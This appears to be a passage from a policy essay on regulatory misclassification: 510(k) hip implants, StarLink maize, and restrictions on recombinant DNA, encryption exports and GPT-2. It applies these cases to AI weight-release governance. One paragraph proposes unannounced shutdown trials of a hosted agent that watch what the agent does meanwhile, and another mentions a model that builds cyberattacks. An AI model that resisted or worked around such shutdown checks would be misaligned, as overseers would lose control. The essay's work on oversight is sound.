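The FDA cleared the ASR XL, a problematic metal-on-metal hip implant, based on its claimed equivalence to earlier devices. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began selling it in the United States in 2005. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the chain of equivalence claims back through 95 devices or parts of them, and the FDA had cleared many of these devices in the same way. A petition to the FDA, *Regulatory Control of Risks*, sought to relax the rules further.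 It argued that metal-on-metal hips were equivalent to metal-and-plastic ones, which were in a lower regulatory class, and that doctors already knew how to control the risks.

The metal surfaces of DePuy's ASR hip implants rubbed together inside patients and shed debris that could destroy the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled the implants in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. About one in eight patients needed another operation within five years. Surgeons can replace a failed implant but cannot always restore the bone and muscle around it, so the harm was only partly recoverable.

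Congress had told the FDA in 1990 to set a schedule for moving such devices to full approval, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. In 2001 a second panel advised keeping metal-on-metal hips in class III because too little was known to control their risks in any other way. The FDA proposed requiring full approval in 2013 and issued the requirement in February 2016 in *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Total Metal-on-Metal Semi-Constrained Hip* (2016). The requirement came more than 28 years after the FDA classified the hips and five and a half years after DePuy's recall.

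It is harder to say whether the lighter process, known as 510(k), was generally unsafe. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that involved a risk of death or serious harm. Devices cleared through 510(k) accounted for 80 (71 per cent), fully approved devices for 21 (19 per cent) and exempt devices for 8 (7 per cent). The researchers concluded that the system needed reform.

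Hall (2011), in *A Delicate Balance*, objected that far more devices take the lighter 510(k) route. The FDA received about 3,500 510(k) submissions a year, compared with 20 to 40 original applications for full approval. Hall counted recalls over the same five years and found that only 0.45 per cent of 510(k) submissions led to such a recall, and 0.22 per cent led to one that a better review could have prevented even in theory. Many of the other recalls resulted from later manufacturing faults. Hall disclosed that he advised a coalition concerned with 510(k) and ran a small device company.

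Hall was right that raw counts prove little, but a rate per submission is not conclusive either, because a recall of 93,000 hips counts the same as a recall of 50 pumps. The two routes are also hard to compare because fully approved devices are riskier to begin with. Hall's count includes 16 recalls of fully approved devices, against perhaps 100 to 200 original applications in five years, though many approvals were for changes to existing devices. Both studies end before the ASR recall. They also cover the performance of the whole system, whereas the FDA had singled out the hips as too risky for the lighter process.

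### StarLink maize

A company that wants to sell a crop engineered to produce its own pesticide must register the pesticide with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which also decides how much of that pesticide is allowed in food. In May 1998, the EPA registered StarLink, an insect-resistant maize from a company that later became part of Aventis, for animal feed and industrial use but not for human food.

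The EPA made this split because StarLink's insecticidal protein broke down slowly in tests that imitated digestion, as some food allergens do. Nobody knew whether it would cause allergies. The EPA did not have to settle the question if people never ate the maize, so it relied on farmers to keep the crop separate. Farmers were supposed to sign agreements and leave a 660-foot buffer around their fields.

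In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that a laboratory had found DNA from StarLink maize in taco shells. Food companies then recalled about 300 products. Farmers had planted StarLink on less than 0.5 per cent of American maize land that year, but pollen blows between fields and grain elevators mix many farmers' crops. Some farmers said nobody had told them about the restrictions. Traces also turned up in seed sold as other varieties.

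Within weeks, Aventis agreed to give up the registration, and the cancellation took effect in February 2001. The following month the EPA announced that it would no longer approve a crop of this kind for feed alone. Removing StarLink took much longer, and grain companies kept testing for it until 2008, when the government advised them they could stop.

Government scientists tested the blood of 17 people who had reported allergic reactions and found no sign that StarLink was responsible. The EPA's outside advisers replied that the test was not good enough to rule StarLink out. StarLink may have harmed nobody's health. Poor supervision of farmers only partly explains the spread. The classification also assumed a degree of separation that the American grain system was never built to provide.

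### Why the classifications went wrong

Four of the five cases involved a *resemblance to something familiar*. By 1986, when the Interior Department settled its drilling exclusions, companies had drilled at least 330 wells in more than 1,000 feet of water. By 2010 they had drilled 3,754, so MMS could easily regard deep water as well tested. But drilling thousands of wells without a blowout taught nobody how to stop one. Similarly, a new AI model may share its predecessor's design and most of its training data, yet be much better at attacking computer networks. The examiner should ask whether the two models are alike in the feature that could do the harm.

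People also *judged the parts separately*, without considering how they would combine. Boeing considered what pilots would do if the nose went down, but not if it went down while several alarms sounded. MMS studied spills at one stage and the well at another, so its environmental documents never connected BP's worst-case figure to the decision to exempt the well. An AI examiner could make the same mistake by testing a model without the search tools or other software that users will connect to it. A developer can list the combinations it offers on its own service, but not everything that others will build around published weights.

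Some activities changed after they were classified. MCAS became four times as powerful, and offshore drilling moved into deeper water while the exclusion's wording stayed the same. A classification should therefore list the facts it depends on and lapse when any of them changes. For an AI agent, these could include which systems it can reach, how much it can spend and how well it scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

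*Assumed containment* did the most damage, because it made a permanent harm look recoverable. Boeing relied on pilots to react in seconds, and the EPA relied on farmers to keep their grain separate. BP said it could handle a spill of 300,000 barrels a day. The government estimated that the well released about a fifth of that at its peak, yet it flowed for 87 days. At San Onofre, by contrast, operators detected the leak while it was small and used existing procedures to shut the reactor down quickly, and almost no radiation escaped.

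An examiner should therefore accept a claim of containment only after a realistic trial. The developer of a hosted agent could shut it down without warning staff, then measure how long the shutdown took and what the agent did in the meantime. A developer who expects licence terms to contain published weights has an even weaker case than the EPA had, because the EPA at least knew who had bought the seed.

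### Calling a case in

One of several remedies that could have caught these mistakes is a power to call a case in, which lets an authority require full approval for a particular activity in an exempt class. MMS had something similar in its exceptions for untested deepwater and unusual technology. But its staff had to notice that an exception applied, and the law gave them only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan.

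A call-in power works only if the authority hears about an activity in time. Developers would need to notify it some weeks before publishing the weights of any model above a modest level of ability, and describe both what is new about the model and what is familiar. Someone outside the team that normally grants exemptions should also be able to trigger the power. Boeing dismissed employees' concerns about relying on one sensor, according to AirlineGeeks. A direct route to the regulator would have let those employees raise their concerns again outside the company.

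Once a model's weights are public, the authority can no longer call in that release. It can still call in the developer's hosted version and next model, and any commercial service that runs the weights for customers. It can also demand the developer's test records, from which hospitals or software companies may learn what kind of attack to expect.

### Auditing exemptions

An authority can instead let companies classify themselves, as European law does for some AI systems, and check a sample of the results. Random sampling finds few mistakes. If auditors check 5 per cent of exemptions and recognize half the mistakes in them, they have a 2.5 per cent chance of finding any given mistake.

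San Onofre shows that even checking the right case may not help. The NRC's inspectors selected the steam generators for review in 2009 but missed the gaps in Edison's evaluation. According to the interview extracts on the blog, the inspector assigned to the evaluation was on about his second inspection of this kind. The guidance for inspecting a steam generator replacement allowed 350 hours, only about 60 of them for the design. An audit needs people who could have done the original analysis, and enough time for them to repeat the important parts.

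One NRC manager quoted there said that operators have usually finished or nearly finished a change before inspectors look at it. That is acceptable for a pump, which engineers can remove. But an auditor has to finish before model weights are published, which makes the audit a short form of approval.

A later audit can still find other planned releases whose exemptions rely on the same faulty test. It can also show whether the developer made an honest mistake or hid something, so the authority can decide whether to let that developer classify its own models in future.

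### Changing the class

Authorities reclassified most of these activities in the end, though at very different speeds.

| Case | Lighter treatment began | Problem became public | Treatment changed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon | 1981–86 | April 2010 | August 2010 | 4 months |
| 737 MAX | March 2017 (certification) | October 2018 | March 2019 (grounding) | 4½ months |
| San Onofre | January 2010 (first installation) | January 2012 | Never | n/a |
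| Metal-on-metal hips | 1987 | August 2010 (ASR recall) | February 2016 | 5½ years |
| StarLink | May 1998 | September 2000 | February 2001 | 5 months |

The three quick changes followed a disaster or a scandal, and in each case the authority could act by emergency order or the company agreed to the change. Even so, one of them took four months, which was too late for the 157 people killed on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. The change for hip implants went through the ordinary procedure of a proposal, public comments and a final order. An authority should be able to suspend the lighter treatment at once and follow the ordinary procedure afterwards, for the same reason that a drug regulator should be able to suspend a medicine during an appeal.

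Expiry dates would prompt a review before any disaster occurs. If the 1986 drilling exclusion had lapsed every five years unless the Interior Department renewed it with new evidence, officials would have reconsidered it four times before BP submitted its plan for Macondo. Renewal can become a formality, though, so each one should have required the department to show how the wells had changed.

Reclassification mostly affects future sales and releases. The FDA's 2016 order stopped manufacturers from selling hip implants without applying for approval, but it did not remove the implants patients already had. If an authority reclassifies a model whose weights are already public, it can stop later developers from publishing similar ones without approval, but it can't clean up the existing copies as the grain industry cleaned up StarLink corn. That cleanup took more than seven years, even though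 companies could test grain as it passed through elevators and mills. Copies of a model on private computers don't pass through any similar place where they could be checked.

### Ending inherited status

The last remedy is to stop automatically giving a new product the same regulatory treatment as its predecessor. According to the University of California, San Francisco (2013), a manufacturer using the FDA's 510(k) process could claim equivalence even to a device that another company had voluntarily recalled, as long as the FDA had not ordered its removal. Public Citizen notes that the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended scrapping the process in 2011.

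Hall's figures are a reason not to go that far, since the great majority of cleared devices had no serious recall. A narrower rule would deal with the hip implants. When an authority recalls a product or finds it dangerous, every later product whose clearance relied on it should lose that clearance until someone has examined it separately. The authority would have to record which earlier products each new one relied on as it grants each clearance. Ardaugh and colleagues had to reconstruct these links for the hip implants afterwards.

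An AI authority could do the same for models that were trained from one another or cleared because they resembled one another. If a published model proved dangerous, the authority could immediately suspend clearances for hosted models that depended on it and for related unreleased weights, but it could do nothing about versions that others had already made and shared.

An authority can end inherited status and still accept the marginal risk argument, under which a second model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already public. If a developer argues that its model is safe because it resembles one the authority cleared, the authority should reject that claim as soon as the earlier model proves dangerous. But the developer might instead argue that its model adds little extra danger because attackers already have the earlier one. That claim can still hold, and may even be stronger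 if the earlier release was a mistake.

DePuy could not have argued that further sales would add no harm, because every additional hip implant endangered another patient. A developer releasing model weights can sometimes make that argument, but it should have to prove that the new model has the same dangerous abilities as the one already released. If the new model is cheaper to run, easier to alter or better at even one kind of attack, the earlier mistake does not justify releasing it.

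## When harmless things were held back, and how the gates were loosened

An authority can also make the opposite mistake and hold back something harmless. This mistake is harder to study because there is no accident to investigate, and the people who lose by the delay may never learn what they missed. Three cases show how gates, or rules and decisions that make people wait for permission, were imposed and later loosened. Scientists and the agency that funded them restricted genetic engineering, the US government licensed exports of encryption, and OpenAI held back its own language model.

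### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. They usually put the result into a bacterium, which copied it while multiplying. Most used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Some feared that an altered strain could carry cancer-causing genes or new antibiotic resistance out of the laboratory. Nobody could have recalled a strain once it had escaped and was reproducing, so the reversibility rule would have put these experiments on the approval track until someone showed that the danger was remote.

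In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first was giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the second was adding DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could infect bacteria (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). The following February about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most work with safeguards. Only four or five people voted against the final statement (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

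In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), under its director Donald Fredrickson, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research. They prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment. The lowest, P1, was close to ordinary laboratory practice, while the highest, P4, required the equivalent of a military biowarfare laboratory. The guidelines bound only NIH-funded researchers, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*).

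Within six months the guidelines clearly needed revision, but NIH had not included a procedure for this. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, admits that they stayed practically frozen for two and a half years, while NIH dealt with lawsuits, public hearings and a dozen bills in Congress. The committee that drafted them had also lacked experts on infection. Two British researchers had presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass genes to other gut bacteria, but the meeting moved too fast to consider it properly. Specialists did not dismiss the fear of a K-12 epidemic until June 1977, at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts.

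After that, NIH loosened the rules step by step.

| Date | What NIH changed | Evidence available by then |
|---|---|---|
| January 1979 | Exempted many experiments, lowered containment for others and created a revision procedure | The Falmouth workshop and meetings of experts on viruses and plant diseases |
| January 1980 | Lowered containment for many experiments with K-12, which about 80 per cent of studies used | Tests in mice |
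| November 1980 | Stopped registering or reviewing about 97 per cent of permitted experiments | More experience, including three known violations that had endangered nobody |
| July 1981 | Exempted K-12 experiments from the guidelines | A request from the local committees that supervised the work, based on further experience |

The tests in mice addressed the original fear most directly. Government scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into K-12 and found the bacteria far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. Opponents had gone to court to block the study. The rules also restricted some of the experiments that could have settled how dangerous the work was. In the preface to a later memoir, Fredrickson writes that the Asilomar scheme "paradoxically hobbled" attempts to determine the risk. An authority that stops an activity for lack of evidence should therefore still allow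 the experiments that would supply it, under the strictest containment available.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, reported that two European groups gained a head start of about a year while American rules prohibited cloning the hepatitis B virus. Some drug companies also had to wait while they built better containment facilities. In Heidelberg, European governments paid for a high-containment laboratory that soon became obsolete when the rules were relaxed.

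The race to make human insulin in bacteria shows how a badly drawn category can distort research. According to Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, a Harvard team had to take its work on the human gene to a military laboratory in England, while a University of California researcher went to France. The start-up Genentech built the gene from chemicals instead. The guidelines did not cover synthetic genes, so Genentech could work in a leased warehouse near San Francisco. The distinction had some basis, since natural DNA might bring unknown sequences with it, but all three teams wanted bacteria that made the same hormone. Genentech won, and Stern thinks it would have beaten the researcher in France even if that work had succeeded.

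Participants still disagreed about whether the caution had been worthwhile. James Watson, who had supported the 1974 letter, later called the pause "a silly emotional response", according to the history of science magazine Distillations. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on NIH's advisory committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the initial caution was prudent, and estimates that the whole episode set research back by two or three years at most. The National Academies later concluded that many of the feared laboratory risks had been greatly overestimated or did not exist.

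The pause lasted about seven months and produced a plan. Most of the avoidable loss came later, when the evidence had improved and NIH had no quick way to act on it. Review also had some value. The Office of Technology Assessment describes an application that didn't mention that its DNA came from an organism able to make a potent nerve toxin. A committee member happened to know the species, and the committee turned the application down.

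### Encryption

In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and exporting it required a licence. Officials feared that foreign governments, terrorists and criminals would use it to hide messages from American intelligence. Companies could usually export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so a 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit one. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message with a 40-bit key in eight days, using idle computers.

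Putting source code on the internet counted as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed a licence. Courts almost never reviewed export licensing decisions, and according to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), a constitutional claim was about the only way to get a review. Bernstein sued on free-speech grounds.

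Bernstein won in the district court in 1996. By then President Clinton had ordered licensing for non-military encryption moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to challenge the new rules too. He won again in August 1997, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the judge suspended her order two weeks later so that the government could appeal. The appeals court also ruled for Bernstein in May 1999. Judge Fletcher, writing for the majority, found that the rules burdened scientific expression by requiring a licence before publication, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. That opinion was set aside when the court agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before any rehearing took place.

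The government had begun to relax the rules at the end of 1996, when it let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for officials to recover the keys. In 1998 it dropped that condition for 56-bit products and allowed stronger encryption for banks and some other industries. From January 2000 companies could export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. Anyone could publish freely available source code after notifying the government.

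Publication had spread encryption beyond the reach of the controls well before that. The US government had published a 56-bit encryption standard in 1977. An American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a stronger program called PGP in 1991, and it quickly spread abroad. The controls exempted printed books, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of a later version and rebuilt the program. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. A determined adversary could get strong encryption for most of the 1990s, whatever the licensing officials decided.

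The controls may still have been useful at first. Many companies sold one version with weak encryption worldwide rather than maintain two, and most customers used whatever came with their software. American intelligence agencies may have read a great deal of traffic as a result. If so, the controls delayed strong encryption much more for ordinary users than for skilled ones. The value of that delay depends on what the agencies learned, and outsiders can't see those records. Public evidence therefore can't settle whether imposing the controls was a mistake, although it can show that they eventually failed to keep strong encryption from determined users.

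The export rules also weakened security long after they ended. Programmers left the weak export settings in their software so that it would still work with older systems. In 2015, 15 years after the government gave up the policy, researchers showed that attackers could trick up-to-date browsers and websites into using those settings.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abusive posts. According to Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI released the versions in this order:

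| Month in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Between releases, OpenAI watched websites and forums known for spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. It found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical skill. OpenAI also gave four outside research groups access to the larger versions. One of them, at Cornell University, found that successive increases in the model's size did less and less to make its text harder for people to detect.

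Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that the monitoring could detect amateurs talking in public, but not a government or a sophisticated criminal group working in private. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

Meanwhile, a student in Munich replicated GPT-2 and decided not to publish the result. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI conceded that secrecy was no longer workable, since it had already described the model and motivated people could reproduce it.

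Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract publicity, and complained that it had kept the model from researchers who could have studied it. No harm was visible, which seemed to support them. Defenders replied that the staged release was meant to give people time to prepare. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) lists what OpenAI hoped to do with that time, including testing for bias and preparing for misuse. It also suggests that a neutral board should choose who gets early access in future, so that outside auditors need not fear losing access if they report something unflattering.

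Both sides are partly right. OpenAI used the nine months to study the model, and the delay probably did little harm. But it never stated in advance what finding would have made it stop, so it is hard to tell what the stages tested. A developer also cannot be sure of completing a staged release. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before publishing the weights, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that someone leaked the weights after 12 days.

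GPT-2 is weak evidence about the models of 2026, though people often cite it as proof that warnings about AI models are overblown. The open-weight GLM-5.3 has about 500 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2 and can build complete cyberattacks by itself, while GPT-2 struggled to write a convincing template message without a person checking it.

### What a quiet outcome can show

When no disaster follows a restriction, the restriction may have been needless or it may have worked. Fredrickson argued that a fair judgement of Asilomar must ignore both the later absence of harm and the later benefits of the research, because nobody at the meeting could have known about either. That is the right way to judge whether people decided sensibly. An authority deciding whether to keep a restriction should instead use everything it has learned since, but the absence of harm while the restriction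 was in force is little evidence about whether it is needed.

The more effective restrictions are, the less officials can learn from a period without disasters about whether the restrictions are needed. Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that an activity is dangerous. If it is, the chance of a disaster within ten years is 50 per cent without restrictions and 5 per cent with them. After ten years without a disaster, officials should put the chance that the activity is dangerous at about 9.5 per cent if the restrictions were in place, and about 5.3 per cent if they were not.

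More useful evidence comes from cases where there was no gate. Brown's replica of GPT-2 was a small test, and the full release in November was a larger one. If a lot of machine-written propaganda had followed, the earlier caution would look wiser.

Researchers can also test the feared mechanism directly, as NIH's scientists did with mice and as examiners can do with privately altered copies of a model's weights. The authority's files are a third source of evidence. If reviewers stopped nothing dangerous in 500 applications, review is probably catching very little, although it may still deter people from applying. One hidden nerve toxin shows that review can matter, but not that every experiment needed it.

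An authority can loosen the rules a little and watch for harm if that harm would be recoverable. NIH did this after 1979, and decades of routine genetic engineering without an epidemic are much stronger evidence of safety than the uneventful years under the original guidelines. An authority can't learn about dangerous model weights this way, because the first relaxation might cause an irreversible disaster.

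### Ways to loosen a gate

Authorities have several devices for moving harmless activities to lighter treatment. They differ most in what happens if everyone neglects them.

| Device | Who has to act | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Graded tiers | The authority, each time it moves an activity down | The activity stays in its tier |
| Expiry date | Whoever wants to keep the restriction | The restriction ends |
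| Scheduled review | The authority, by a fixed date | The restriction stays, but everyone can see the missed date |
| Request for a lower class | The developer, with evidence | The restriction stays |

Graded tiers make each change small. NIH could reduce containment for one kind of experiment without deciding whether all genetic engineering was safe, and could tighten the rules again if something went wrong. Graded tiers suit a hosted model better than a weight release, which can hardly be done in stages.

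Expiry dates put pressure on officials to justify a restriction, but officials can find ways around them. The law behind many American export controls lapsed in August 1994. President Clinton kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency, and from the end of 1996 they included the encryption rules that Bernstein was fighting. Expiry is also risky when harm would be permanent. If an approval requirement expires through neglect, a developer can publish dangerous weights the next day, whereas an expired exemption returns control to the authority. For irreversible releases, a scheduled review is safer. The authority would have to publish its reasons for keeping each restriction and could be taken to court if it missed the review date.

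NIH's 1979 procedure shows how a review can work without a new law each time. NIH had to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before its advisory committee met. The committee discussed the proposal and the public's comments in an open meeting, and then the director decided. NIH often made minor revisions every quarter. It had also added 14 members to the committee, including six who were not biologists, so critics could no longer say that molecular biologists were simply approving their own work.

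A new type of medical device with no earlier equivalent automatically goes into class III, the FDA's strictest class, even if it poses little danger. Since 1997, manufacturers have been able to use the De Novo procedure to ask the FDA to put such a device in a lower class. They must show that general rules, or special conditions written for that type of device, are enough to control the risks. Until 2012 they first had to apply through the ordinary 510(k) route and fail, but they can now apply directly. In 2018 the FDA used De Novo to authorize IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images.

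A successful request creates a class that similar devices can join through 510(k). An AI authority could do the same for a type of model, such as small speech recognizers with no voice-cloning ability. Later developers would then need to prove only that their models belong to the class. The first applicant, however, pays for evidence that its competitors then use. The authority could share that cost or charge later applicants part of it. As with the metal hips, the authority would also need the power to suspend the whole class if one member proved dangerous.

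### Who keeps a gate shut

An authority can reverse a wrongful refusal to release a model's weights, but it cannot reverse a wrongful release. This is the main reason for accepting more wrongful refusals. But it assumes that the authority will notice its mistake and want to correct it, and some people may benefit from keeping the weights unreleased.

Officials are among them, because the public can see the harm from a bad approval more easily than the harm from a slow one. A former FDA reviewer recalls in the magazine Regulation (2024) that after four months his team was ready to recommend approving human insulin made by engineered bacteria. His supervisor refused to go ahead so soon because people would say they had rushed if anything went wrong later. This is one person's recollection, and the fear did little damage in that case, since the FDA approved the insulin after five months, when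 its average for new drugs was 30.5. But a supervisor who worries about looking hasty after four months has no obvious reason to stop worrying after 14.

Organizations can also outlive their original purpose. In 1980 and 1981 some scientists, including organizers of Asilomar, proposed abolishing NIH's advisory committee and making the guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson and the committee's chair kept the committee, and in April 1982 NIH loosened the guidelines but kept them compulsory for institutions it funded. The committee later began reviewing experiments that put new genes into patients. Those experiments had real risks, and a volunteer died in one in 1999, so it may have been fortunate that the committee survived. Still, a committee's members are poorly placed to judge whether anyone still needs them. Companies that have paid for approval may also defend the requirement because it burdens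 their next competitor.

The two American restrictions may have loosened at such different speeds partly because the agencies behind them had different interests. NIH existed to promote biomedical research, and the Office of Technology Assessment called regulation antithetical to NIH's mission. NIH therefore had good reason to relax its rules once it had a procedure for doing so, and it exempted most experiments within five years of issuing the rules. Encryption controls served intelligence agencies, which lost something with each relaxation, and the government was still defending those controls in court eight years after PGP appeared. But an agency like NIH may loosen a restriction too soon.

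The longer a mistaken refusal is likely to last, the higher the chance of harm should be before an authority refuses a release. In the earlier example, a 0.1 per cent chance of €10 billion of harm was about enough to justify a refusal that would cost €10 million if it was wrong. If the mistaken refusal costs €10 million a year and the authority takes ten years to reverse it, the chance of harm has to be about 1 per cent. An authority that wants to refuse releases on slight suspicion should therefore publish how long its past refusals lasted and how many it reversed.
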